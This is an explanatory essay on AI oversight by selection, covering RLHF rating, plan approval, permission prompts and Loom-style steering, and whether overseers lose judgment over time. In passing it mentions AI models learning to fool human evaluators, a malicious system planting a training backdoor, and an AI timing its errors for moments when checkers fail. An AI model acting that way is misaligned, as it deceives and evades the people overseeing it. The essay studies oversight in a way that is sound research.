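# Does choosing among AI-generated options erode the human overseer's own judgment?

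## How people oversee AI by choosing among its proposals

In selection-based oversight, an AI system makes proposals and a human overseer picks, ranks, approves or rejects them. Companies use this arrangement to train chatbots, researchers have proposed it for running large projects, and people who let an AI agent work on their computer use it when they respond to the agent's requests for permission. It saves time because reading a plan is usually faster than writing one. But the overseer has to be able to tell a good proposal from a bad one. People have traditionally learned much of that skill by doing the work themselves, and an overseer who only chooses does less of it. The skill might fade as a result, or it might hold steady, or even grow because the overseer sees far more proposals than anyone could write. Evidence on this question comes from fields including memory research and professional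 Go.

### From a rater's click to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that helped turn raw language models into chatbots, relies on comparisons. A paid rater sees a question, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together, and two answers from a language model, then clicks on the better one. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) also describes projects in which raters rank whole groups of answers, or score six or more answers from 1 to 5 before ranking them. Comparing two answers remains the base case because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate.

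The click leaves a record of the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Engineers use many such records to train a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that makes it output a single score instead of text. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores to the clicks. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the assumption that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. Write x for the score of answer A and y for the score of answer B. Then:

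P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and the formula turns it into a probability of about 0.69 that a rater will prefer A. Now the rater clicks on A. The training procedure charges the reward model a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it had given to that click, which here is about 0.37, and then adjusts the model to make the penalty smaller. In effect it widens the gap a little. Had the rater clicked on B, a choice to which the model gave only 0.31, the penalty would have been about 1.17, and the adjustment would have pushed the gap the other way more than twice as hard. So once a reward model has begun to lean the right way, one mistaken click does more damage than one correct click repairs. (Only the gap matters, incidentally. Add ten to both scores and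 every prediction stays the same.)

Shaping a model takes relatively few human comparisons. The alignment researcher Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, put the number for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, at around 50,000. After that, the reward model scores answers that no person has read, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Raters' judgments therefore influence the model well beyond the answers they compared.

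*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, because raters work under time pressure, follow ambiguous instructions and may reward wrong answers that sound confident. Lambert adds that raters tend to favour long answers, tidy formatting, strong openings and flattery. AI systems now make a large share of the comparisons that people used to make, though according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert also lists as an open question how repetitive labelling shifts raters' own preferences. That question is more about taste than ability, but it is closely related to whether raters lose skill.

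### Choosing among plans and approving actions

In 2023 Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposed the open agency model, a way of using AI on large jobs. He contrasted it with the familiar picture of a single powerful agent that has a goal, makes its own plans and acts on them. An open agency separates these tasks. Generative models produce a range of plans on request, and other models find faults in the plans and help compare them. People weigh the plans, send some back for revision and choose one. Most plans are discarded, as most drafts from a language model already are. Separate agents then carry out the parts of the chosen plan, each with a budget and a schedule.

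Drexler had in mind work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which combines many skills over months or years. The planner must spell out the plan because others have to execute it, and an overseer can read what they read. A badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The roles are separate, but the same very capable model could in principle fill several of them. The human can end up contributing quite little. Picking one plan out of eight conveys three bits of information, however long the plans are, and everything else in the chosen plan comes from the machine. Overseers can contribute more by requesting revisions, provided they can see what needs revising.

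Permission requests are the most ordinary case. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to act, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask the user to allow or refuse a risky step before they take it. The user usually sees only the proposed action and has to think of the alternatives, so approving it can be harder than choosing between displayed options, even though it takes only a keystroke. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, notes that developers often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what that person verifies, what information they have, or how anyone tracks their accuracy. If that person could not have spotted an error, their approval makes an unchecked result look checked.

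### Whether judging is easier than making

Rating, planning and approving in this way all assume that evaluating a proposal is easier than generating one. For example, solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking a filled-in grid takes a minute. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that generating means searching a vast space of possibilities, while evaluating means looking at one candidate. The same assumption underlies a good deal of engineering that involves no human. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls it the working premise of methods such as best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes many answers and a scoring program keeps the best.

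Researchers who work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) openly disagree about the premise because so much depends on it. If it holds, humans can leave most of the research on controlling AI to the AI systems themselves and only check the results.

Leike makes the fullest case that judging work is easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe that many formal problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find (the conjecture that P does not equal NP, still unproved). Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers compare smartphones they could not build, and managers judge employees in a fraction of the hours the employees work. Leike also cites peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes upwards of 1,000 hours. Four reviewers together spend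 about 12 hours reviewing it, yet separate committees reached the same accept-or-reject decision 77 percent of the time.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would agree 62.5 percent of the time, because both would reject most papers. Committees that share a blind spot can also agree and both be wrong. Reviewers do get some signal from twelve hours of reading, but the figure does not show that they reliably pick out good research.

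Leike himself names exceptions, where judging something is harder than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Dietary supplements are often poor quality because buyers would need a laboratory to test them. Code may be harder to check than to write if the reviewer can't risk running it, and deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to judge than honest work. He gives the example of a malicious system that plants a hidden backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, which a reviewer would not look for without knowing it was possible.

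Wentworth (2024) argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that cases like these are the norm. He is responding to Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, to whom he attributes the view that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth says that thorough research into a random item in his house, such as the keyboard, desk or refrigerator, would usually reveal a flaw that makes the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for the flaw, so it doesn't affect sales and the manufacturer has no reason to remove it. He concludes that the incompetence of the person delegating is a major bottleneck, and that it will also be one when people delegate research to AI.

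The discussion under Wentworth's post adds arguments for both positions. When a contractor delivers a large chunk of code, specifying what it should do precisely enough for a computer to verify may be as much work as writing it. A reviewer may also have to check code that uses parts of the language they don't understand well, which they could have avoided by writing it themselves. And if a hundred people each build one part of a product that then fails, a worker may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether their own part was sound. One commenter objects that a buyer with little time needs only a refrigerator that makes life better than it was, not the best possible one, and that civilisation depends on people relying on work they could not do themselves.

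Much of the disagreement is about how reliable a check has to be. Shoppers can live with many mediocre refrigerators, but even one well-hidden flaw in a powerful AI system's proposals may be unacceptable. Training can add to the problem, because a system rewarded for approval can succeed with proposals whose faults the overseer misses. Leike accepts this and expects models at some stage to learn to fool their human evaluators. Wentworth's buyer fails because he cannot write a good checklist, though he could probably apply one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports a similar split in language models. The grading rubrics they write are much worse than human ones because the models are poor at forming criteria, though better at applying them. People may not divide in the same way, but the result suggests that evaluation involves at least two abilities, and that one of them, forming the criteria,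 is itself a kind of generation.

Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, takes a middle position that seems closer to the truth than either extreme. People have a good record of evaluating work that experiments or formal proof can check. Conceptual work can be checked only by humans thinking about it, which Carlsmith regards as a comparatively weak check. He also separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader who trusts a colleague to be trying honestly can check the colleague's paper less closely. That kind of trust is harder to establish with an AI system, so the reader has to check its work more closely.

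Leike has since narrowed his claim. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he was more optimistic than ever about alignment overall, but his reasons depended on people still being able to read and understand what models produced. He reported little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success, and he expected that many current methods would no longer work the same way once models act in ways people can't understand.

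Two more recent works suggest that the difficulty of checking AI output depends on who checks it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that an AI system can produce a derivation or a literature review in moments, but the time needed to evaluate it depends on its novelty and the researcher's expertise, among other things. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses scientists who delegate whole studies to agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are the hardest to verify. To check the result, a researcher has to work out how the computation ought to go and then compare each step against that understanding. Someone who did the work personally would have developed this understanding along the way. Evaluation is therefore easy for overseers who already have it, and the premise behind selection-based oversight partly depends on how many such overseers there are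 and whether they keep that understanding.

### Unaided judgment and how to measure it

Unaided judgment is the ability to tell better options from worse ones without the AI's help. An unaided test is any measurement of a person's performance after the AI has been removed. To measure judgment this way, the experimenter prepares problems the person has not seen before, each with several possible answers whose relative quality is known from an independent source. The person ranks the answers without the AI's ratings or explanations, and the experimenter counts how many pairs are in the right order. Five answers make ten pairs, so an overseer who gets eight right scores 80 percent, while guessing scores 50 percent on average. Statisticians often report the same result as Kendall's tau, the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here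 is 0.6.

An independent source of correct answers is harder to find in some fields than in others. In programming it can be a set of tests, and in medicine a biopsy. In chess or Go it can be an engine, a program that plays the game and rates moves, and is now far stronger than any human. For a business strategy or a research agenda, there may be nothing better than other experts, who disagree. Leike said that labelers agreed roughly 70 to 80 percent of the time on OpenAI's own tasks. A test that uses one such labeler as its answer key cannot detect fine differences in skill.

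Skill at producing answers, attention, and willingness to disagree can all be mistaken for unaided judgment. Many good editors could not have written the novels they edit, and a test that asks overseers for a fresh answer likewise measures their ability to produce answers rather than judge them. A capable overseer who approves a plan without reading it has failed, but might have noticed its flaws on a careful reading. Repeating the task with more time and a reward for accuracy should restore that overseer's performance. An overseer may also see that the AI's preferred option is worse and accept it anyway, because a deadline is near or because overruling the system means explaining the decision to a manager. An experimenter can detect this by asking for a private ranking before the AI's recommendation appears and comparing it with the final decision.

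### A careless choice today and a lost skill tomorrow

Automation bias is the tendency, when making a decision, to accept a machine's suggestion and give too little weight to evidence against it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* describes the typical case, in which a plausible result gets a "cursory nod" from a researcher who is tired or trusts the agent more than the evidence warrants. Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *How does AI reshape worker quality in the AI Age?*, cite earlier findings that workers rely more on AI advice for harder tasks, where the AI is less accurate, and that heavy workloads reduce oversight when the AI's errors need more scrutiny.

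Deskilling is a lasting decline in a skill that happens because a machine has taken over the work that used it. From the outside, it can look the same as a temporary lapse. For example, two engineers might each approve the same faulty database change late on a Friday. On Monday, rested and without the AI, both rank that change against three alternatives. One immediately puts it last, while the other still can't see what is wrong with it. The first engineer needs a better approval process, or perhaps just fewer approvals late on Fridays, but a slower, calmer process won't help the second.

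Even the second case is not evidence of deskilling on its own, because that engineer may never have been able to spot the fault. Showing a decline requires an earlier measurement of skill or a comparable group of people who worked differently. Each problem could also worsen the other. An overseer who stops weighing the options gets no practice at it, and one whose skill has slipped has more reason to rely on the AI. Oversight can also fail without either problem, for instance when a skilled and attentive overseer never receives the information that would have exposed the flaw.

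### The question in testable form

After months of choosing among an AI system's proposals, how well does an overseer rank new options alone, compared with someone who spent those months producing answers and with someone who did neither?

An experiment could randomly assign programmers who design databases to three groups for six months. One group would choose among AI designs, the second would write its own designs without AI, and the third would do unrelated work. Everyone would take a test without AI at the start and another, with new designs, at the end. People remember material they produced better than material they only received (the generation effect), which is one reason to expect the second group to do best, although remembering a design is different from judging one.

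The result is hard to interpret without the resting group. Suppose all three groups start at 80 percent, the producers finish at 82 and the choosers at 74. If the resting group also falls to 74, the programmers lost skill from lack of practice, and choosing didn't prevent that loss or add to it. If the resting group falls only to 78, that would suggest choosing did harm, perhaps because the choosers adopted the AI's mistakes as their own standards. If it falls to 68, choosing preserved some of the skill that would otherwise have been lost, even though the choosers still scored below the producers.

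Results for beginners need to be interpreted separately. Beginners start near chance, so they have no skill to lose, and if those who choose among designs end up behind those who produce them, the choosers have learned less rather than gotten worse. The result will also depend on whether a study matches the two groups by hours or by number of designs. Choosers will get through many more designs per hour, so matching hours gives them the advantage of variety, while matching designs gives producers far more time on each one. An employer deciding how overseers should spend the working week will mostly want the comparison by hours.

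## The case that choosing erodes judgment

The worry that overseers lose their skill is older than generative AI. Its best-known statement is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers had automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the remaining tasks to a human operator. The operator watched the machinery for most of a shift, but had to notice when something went wrong, work out the cause and take over.

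### What Bainbridge saw in the control room

Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, making the output swing around the target. This sense of timing deteriorates without use, so a former expert who has been watching a machine may perform like a beginner after taking over. The takeover also tends to come at a bad time, because a plant usually needs a human only when something unusual has happened.

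Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and whose successors would never have done so.

Monitoring was itself hard. Even a highly motivated person can watch for rare events for only about half an hour before attention slips. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also had to judge whether the computer's decisions were acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible, because the company had installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator did.

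Bainbridge wrote only a few lines about computers that give advice, but that case is the closest to selection-based oversight. Operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and they get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She also wondered whether operators would know less about the plant if its display were so clear that they didn't have to think about it. Her remedies were a short period of manual control in every shift or, if managers dismissed that idea, practice on a simulator. Operators of the most successful systems might need the most training, because their ordinary work would give them the least experience.

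Bainbridge's paper draws on a handful of studies and doesn't measure a decline in anyone's skill. Some of the difficulties it describes have little to do with lost skill. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who takes over without that feel is badly informed but as able as before. An overseer choosing among written plans often has time to catch up, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed.

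### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to AI, the argument is that judgment needs practice, and choosing among options gives less practice than producing them. Skills decay without use, so the overseer's judgment would weaken. The overseer would then rely more on the AI and practise even less. The decline would be hard for the overseer to notice, so nobody would step in.

All five premises are empirical, and each could be false. The claims about practice, choosing and decay are enough to imply that judgment declines. Growing reliance would make the decline self-reinforcing, and poor self-knowledge would explain why careful people let it happen.

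**Judgment needs practice.** The argument that choosing erodes judgment works only if this practice has to include making things, or at least something else that choosing doesn't supply. If practice at judging is enough, someone who compares designs all day gets plenty of it. Bainbridge thought judging alone wasn't enough, because people build up their picture of a system by acting on it and finding out whether they were right. One way to test this is to compare judges who can do the work with judges who can't.

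**Choosing gives less practice than producing.** *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) assumes a version of this premise in its equations. Each task closes some fraction of the gap between a person's present skill and full mastery, and the fraction is far smaller when the person uses AI. Suppose someone's skill is 0.5 out of 1, and an unaided task closes a tenth of the gap while an assisted one closes a hundredth. One unaided task raises the skill to 0.55, and matching that takes about ten assisted tasks. An overseer who reviews ten designs in the time it takes to write one would therefore gain about as much skill as someone who writes one, so the premise is much safer as a claim about practice per design than per hour. Learning experiments can test the premise directly.

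**Unused skill decays.** This argument has the most research behind it, at least for skills that people stop using altogether. Drawing on that research, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) report in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that mentally demanding skills fade more than physical ones. They extend the claim to people who keep doing a job but hand over part of the thinking. Their example is a study of airline pilots who had trained to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with heavy automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact, while their ability to keep track of the aircraft's position and recognise failed instruments had declined badly. Macnamara and colleagues expect AI assistants to damage skills more than autopilots do, because the assistants take over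 more of the thinking. This was a prediction, as they knew of no research in 2024 on how AI assistants affected users' skill. It can be checked by testing how well professionals who work with AI perform without it.

**A weaker judge leans more on the AI.** Huang and Vishnoi (2026) built a mathematical model around this premise in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. People in the model delegate more when the AI does better than they do alone, and less when it does worse. Their skill grows on the tasks they do themselves and shrinks on the ones they delegate. If the share of delegated tasks is fixed, skill settles at a single level, but if the share responds to performance, almost everyone drifts to either full skill with no delegation or no skill with total delegation.

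Whether a person ends up fully skilled or loses all their skill depends on how much they delegate at the start. At the paper's default settings, the AI has a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who starts with equal skill becomes fully skilled if they begin by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and loses all their skill if they begin above that. Better AI lowers this threshold. If the AI's skill is 0.8, a person who matches it has to start by delegating less than about 11 percent. This assumes that people keep adjusting their reliance to results, and an employer who fixed the share of unaided work would break that feedback loop. Experiments that track both skill and reliance are needed to show whether real overseers behave this way.

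**The decline is hard to notice in oneself.** People know when they have given up a task, but Macnamara and colleagues point out that a surgeon who operates with an AI assistant still sees successful operations and may take them as proof of undiminished skill. The best direct evidence concerns momentary lapses rather than lasting decline. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily caught the faults that made a check fail, but they often missed the silent ones and remained highly confident. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one remembered paying attention again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

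However, missing a hidden bug is different from losing the ability to find it, and people sometimes notice that loss. One interviewee said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Comparing overseers' estimates of their own skill with their scores on unaided tests would show how often they fail to notice a decline.

An organisation can also knowingly let skill decline. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, simulated an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for errors together. The managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error. Even so, they pay for less practice when the checker is better, because extra human skill is less valuable while the checker is running. Between the weakest checker and the strongest, the share of errors the organisation catches rises from 86.8 to 99.3 percent in normal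 operation but falls from 75 to 21.5 percent when the checker first fails.

The managers haven't made a mistake, because over a long period in which the checkers sometimes work and sometimes fail, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15 percent for the one with the weakest. But these averages are correct only if errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. If an AI system could time its errors for the outages, the organisation with the strongest checker might miss a larger share than the one with the weakest.

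### From control rooms to AI agents

Technical AI researchers have published little on the subject. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling, although a keyword search will miss papers that use other words. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), who study how people use AI, give the fullest recent statement of the case in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and summarize their position as "Oversight degrades the overseer."

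Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce plans, actions and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. As users hand over more of the work, they have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, and those habits weaken. Training on human feedback adds a problem that had no counterpart in the plants Bainbridge described. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next round of proposals is then harder to scrutinise, even if the overseer's skill hasn't changed.

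Much of their evidence concerns fatigue, misplaced trust and lost context, all of which a break or a better display might fix. There is less evidence of a lasting loss of judgment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes the same dilemma and cites a study in which doctors found fewer precancerous growths in unassisted colonoscopies after AI came into routine use.

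Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to doubt that adaptation will be easy, but they don't show that skill is declining.

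Most of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would keep overseers alert. Users would record their own decision before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, and work without targets that reward fast approval. Managers would plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the overseer caught them. A smaller group of remedies is meant to support lasting skill, chiefly through regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that, for risky actions, the agent might offer several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. This fits poorly with the case against choosing, because it treats choosing among alternatives as a protection, at least compared with approving one proposal at a time.

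The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) addresses the argument to regulators and employers. It describes three forces that reinforce one another: automation bias, deskilling, and laws that can require a human reviewer but cannot ensure that the reviewer is still competent. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and suggests that the lawyer eventually loses the ability to sense when someone has strategically left out a clause. The article proposes testing whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI, because oversight "stops being a safeguard and becomes a signature" when the overseer could not.

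The article asserts that the answer is already no in many cases, but gives no measurements. Its test also measures the ability to produce the work, not the ability to judge it. The article calls for rules that require reviewers to show they can override the system, structured practice without AI, and more people who can explain AI systems to democratic institutions.

Aviation is the model for structured practice. According to the World Economic Forum article, pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, though the American rules are looser. Gan and Gan report that the American aviation regulator has encouraged manual flying since 2013, but that government auditors found in 2016 that the regulator was not well equipped to determine how often pilots did it. The rules for nuclear power are stricter. A reactor operator who works too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision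 before returning to duty, and every operator takes a test each year. Gan and Gan suggest a similar scheme for people who check AI, who would do a minimum amount of checking without aid, take periodic tests without aid, and work under supervision if they fell short.

### When skill settles and when it collapses

If people's skill fades as they practise less, it matters whether the fading stops. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) explores this with a three-variable model of a typical adult. X is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Y is crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill gained through experience. Both use an IQ-style scale on which 100 is average. M (Z in the paper) is the capability of machines.

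Without AI, the two human scores change each year according to:

dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

Each score decays in proportion to its own level and grows from a constant input and from the other score, because reasoning helps people acquire knowledge and knowledge helps them reason. The scores settle at about X = 88 and Y = 105, where gains and losses cancel.

AI enters by changing the four coefficients attached to X and Y. The size of the change depends on R, which is machine capability divided by a combined human score C:

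M = K + 0.22X + 0.31Y

C = 100 + (X + Y − 200)/1.82

H = R⁴/(1 + R⁴), where R = M/C

K is the part of machine capability that doesn't depend on human ability. H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of AI's full effect has occurred. The model assumes that machines change much faster than people, so M is always at the level the formula gives.

Suppose AI affects only the link from reasoning to knowledge, perhaps because people who look up answers stop working them out. The link's coefficient, 0.161, then becomes 0.161 × (1 + wH), where w is the effect at full strength. A w of −0.5 would eventually halve the link, −1 would cancel it, and −1.5 would reverse it, so that more reasoning would reduce knowledge.

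Set K to 12 and start at the resting point without AI. Machine capability is 63.9 and the combined human score is 95.7, so R is 0.67 and H is about 0.17. With w at −0.5, reasoning supplies 12.9 points of knowledge a year instead of 14.1, and knowledge starts to fall by about 1.2 points a year. With w at −1.5, it starts to fall by 3.5. Lower knowledge then drags down reasoning. The combined human score drops proportionally faster than machine capability, so R rises and AI's effect grows. Solving the equations gives these resting points:

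| Full-strength effect of AI on the link (w) | Reasoning (X) | Knowledge (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no effect) | 88 | 105 |
| −0.5 (link halved) | 79 | 88 |
| −1 (link cancelled) | 70 | 70 |
| −1.5 (link reversed) | none | none |

In the last row, the two scores cannot settle at a positive level. When w = −1.5 and K is a little below 11.98, the model has a stable resting point and, below it, an unstable one that marks how far a shock can push a person before they stop recovering. As K rises, the two points move closer together, then meet and vanish at K = 11.98 in a saddle-node bifurcation. Recovery from small shocks takes longer as K approaches this threshold, increasing from 28 years when K is 2 below it to 431 years when K is 0.005 below it.

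With the published settings, this kind of collapse first becomes possible at w = −1.234. For that to happen, AI at full strength would have to make reasoning reduce knowledge, not just stop it from building knowledge, which is hard to picture. The stable point also vanishes at a knowledge score of 33, below the range of 40 to 140 that Jolakoski and colleagues treat as interpretable elsewhere in the paper. The table's middle rows, where people lose a good deal and then stop losing more, are a more plausible warning.

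Nobody has measured w, or the corresponding effects on the other three coefficients. Jolakoski and colleagues vary them, and positive values make both human scores rise. They also say that K and the weights in the formula for M are difficult to estimate. No one can tell from the ageing data how much of a person's knowledge is maintained by reasoning and how much by the constant input, and the threshold for collapse depends on that division. If the constant input supplied none of the knowledge, collapse would become possible at w = −0.89, and if it supplied 30 percent, only at −1.87. Jolakoski and colleagues know of no multi-year record of people using AI that could be used to estimate these numbers.

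The model also omits how much a person relies on AI and how well they oversee it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) does model reliance. In its simulations, average human capability stays above 0.8 out of 1 until AI capability reaches about 0.8, then drops to 0.16 by the time AI capability reaches 0.9. Requiring the simulated people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI nearly doubles the capability they retain.

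The inputs can't support that much precision. Park and colleagues estimate a forgetting rate for each of four fields from a single result per field. For aviation, they treat a 38 percent failure rate among pilots on one task as a 38 percent fall in capability. Their model, like the main version of Huang and Vishnoi's, also counts every task as either practised or delegated. An overseer who compares five AI designs, finds a flaw in four and picks the fifth has done something in between. The most important gap in the case for erosion is evidence of how much practice this provides.

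## The cases that choosing preserves judgment, or that oversight can do without it

Some people think choosing among proposals preserves an overseer's judgment, because comparing them all day gives more practice than writing one at a time. Others think the overseer's ability to judge alone is the wrong thing to protect, because the quality of decisions depends on how well the human and the AI perform together. If overseers judged poorly once the AI was gone, that would count against the first view but not the second.

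### Comparison as practice

An overseer who reads five AI-generated database designs can compare ten pairs, possibly in less time than it takes to write one design. If people learn to judge by comparing, the mathematical models of skill loss underestimate how much this task helps the overseer's judgment.

The designs may also differ from anything the overseer would have written. A programmer who always works alone mostly sees designs shaped by their own habits. An AI system might divide the data into tables in a way the programmer has never tried, and comparing that layout with a familiar one makes the drawbacks of each easier to notice. If some of the designs are very good, the programmer also gets a better idea of what good work looks like.

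Teachers already use evaluation in this way. To test which kind of judging teaches more, Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues had business students spend 30 minutes judging example essays before writing one of their own. Half of the students applied a list of criteria, and the other half compared the essays with each other.

This argument depends, though, on the overseer getting feedback about the options, and on the options differing in ways that matter. An overseer who picks a plan may find out how it turned out, but rarely learns how the rejected ones would have done. In Go or chess, an engine can grade every rejected move, so a player can learn from the whole comparison, but nobody can grade rejected business strategies that way, and an overseer might repeat the same mistake for years. And if all five designs come from one model and have the same flaw, comparing them won't reveal it.

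### Steering a language model by selection

*Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) proposes a way of working in which the person does little except choose. It presents this as an alternative to OpenAI's plan at the time to hand much of alignment research to AI assistants under human oversight.

Their proposal uses base models, which are language models trained only to predict how a document continues. A base model given the same opening twice will usually produce two different continuations. It has no stable goal, loses coherence in long documents and drifts away from reality. Developers usually treat these traits as faults and try to train them away, partly through RLHF. Kees and janus would rather keep the model as it is, with its broad knowledge and many ideas, and have a person keep track of what the project is for and what is true. The model's unreliability matters less to someone who keeps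 only the best results, because a bad continuation wastes only a few seconds and an occasional brilliant one makes up for that time.

janus, a pseudonymous researcher, built a program called Loom for this purpose. The user writes an opening and the model generates several continuations. The user picks one, perhaps changes a few words, and has the model continue from there. Loom keeps every branch in a tree, so the user can return to an earlier point and try another direction. janus describes generating anywhere from a handful of continuations to more than 100 before picking one, and usually making the next choice within a paragraph. The largest of janus's trees had about 10,000 pages, and its longest single branch had about 300.

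Choosing this often lets a person contribute much more than an overseer who picks one of eight finished plans, which conveys at most three bits. If a Loom user picks one of four continuations after every paragraph, each choice conveys up to two bits. At three paragraphs a page, the choices could add up to 1,800 bits over 300 pages. janus reports being able to "steer the text anywhere I wished without having to write a word", but could control only a limited number of features of the text at once, and felt that far more came out of the system than went in.

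Kees and janus think choosing among a base model's branches strengthens human agency because the human is "the only one steering". An AI agent has something like preferences of its own, which influence the work in ways the user can't see. A base model, in their account, has no lasting preferences, so the user's many small choices all move the work in a direction the user picked. The user can also drop a bad branch before its errors build up.

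They also argue that seeing many continuations of the same text gives the user a feel for what the model tends to do and how a small change in wording affects it. janus credits long hours of such use with an understanding of why models reason better when they write out their steps, about two years before most people recognised this. janus writes that "Cyborgs are the most powerful human overseers", because they can predict a model well enough to notice when it does something odd, and expects this skill to carry over to stronger models.

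This is mostly skill at understanding the model, which is different from unaided judgment about the subject. A programmer could become good at predicting what a model will write about databases without getting better at telling a sound design from an unsound one. But janus also often selects text in styles that janus finds hard to write, which suggests that a person can judge some work they couldn't produce. However, janus says that GPT-3, the model behind most of this experience, had not been much direct help with alignment research.

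### What the cyborgism proposal concedes

Kees and janus describe three ways their plan could fail. One is that it might not work, since much of the evidence is anecdotal, and people could waste time building tools nobody needs.

It might also lead researchers to build the autonomous agents it was meant to avoid. Kees and janus compare this to designing a missile. Engineers can improve the missile's shape and the aiming system on the ground, but wind limits its accuracy, so the obvious next step is to add an onboard computer that steers. Similarly, when a person steers a language model, it is tempting to train a model on that person's choices so that it can make them instead, which saves time and removes the person. Kees and janus worry most that the tools might help people who make AI more powerful as much as people who try to make it safe.

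A decline in the user's judgment isn't one of the three. They come closest in a separate warning that people might build systems in which the human isn't really the source of agency, because nobody has a precise account of what being the source means.

In the comments, one reader argued that it is wrong to say simply that the human steers, because the model also influences where the text goes. A user can reject every continuation shown, but can't select one that the model never produces. Another reader described losing any sense of a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, and warned others to get enough sleep. janus replied that seeing several continuations at once had made it easier to stay detached, because each one looked like an arbitrary pick from many possibilities. If that is right, showing alternatives protects people from being swayed by a single persuasive text.

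A third reader doubted that cyborgism would speed up research by even 50 percent. The human is the slow part of the system, so agents that don't wait for a human would overtake it. Most overseers today work with agents or with chatbots trained on human feedback, and they often see a finished plan instead of a paragraph, so what janus learned from steering a base model may not apply to them.

### Protecting the pair instead of the person

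The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that humans by nature build thinking systems partly from non-biological parts. He thinks recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. On this view, an overseer's low score without AI might be no more alarming than an accountant's slowness without a spreadsheet, which worries few people.

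In the same spirit, Haupt and Brynjolfsson have proposed replacing tests of AI alone with "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve tasks jointly, according to *UpBench* (2025). *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that the need for AI that works with people outweighs the difficulty of changing how the field evaluates AI.

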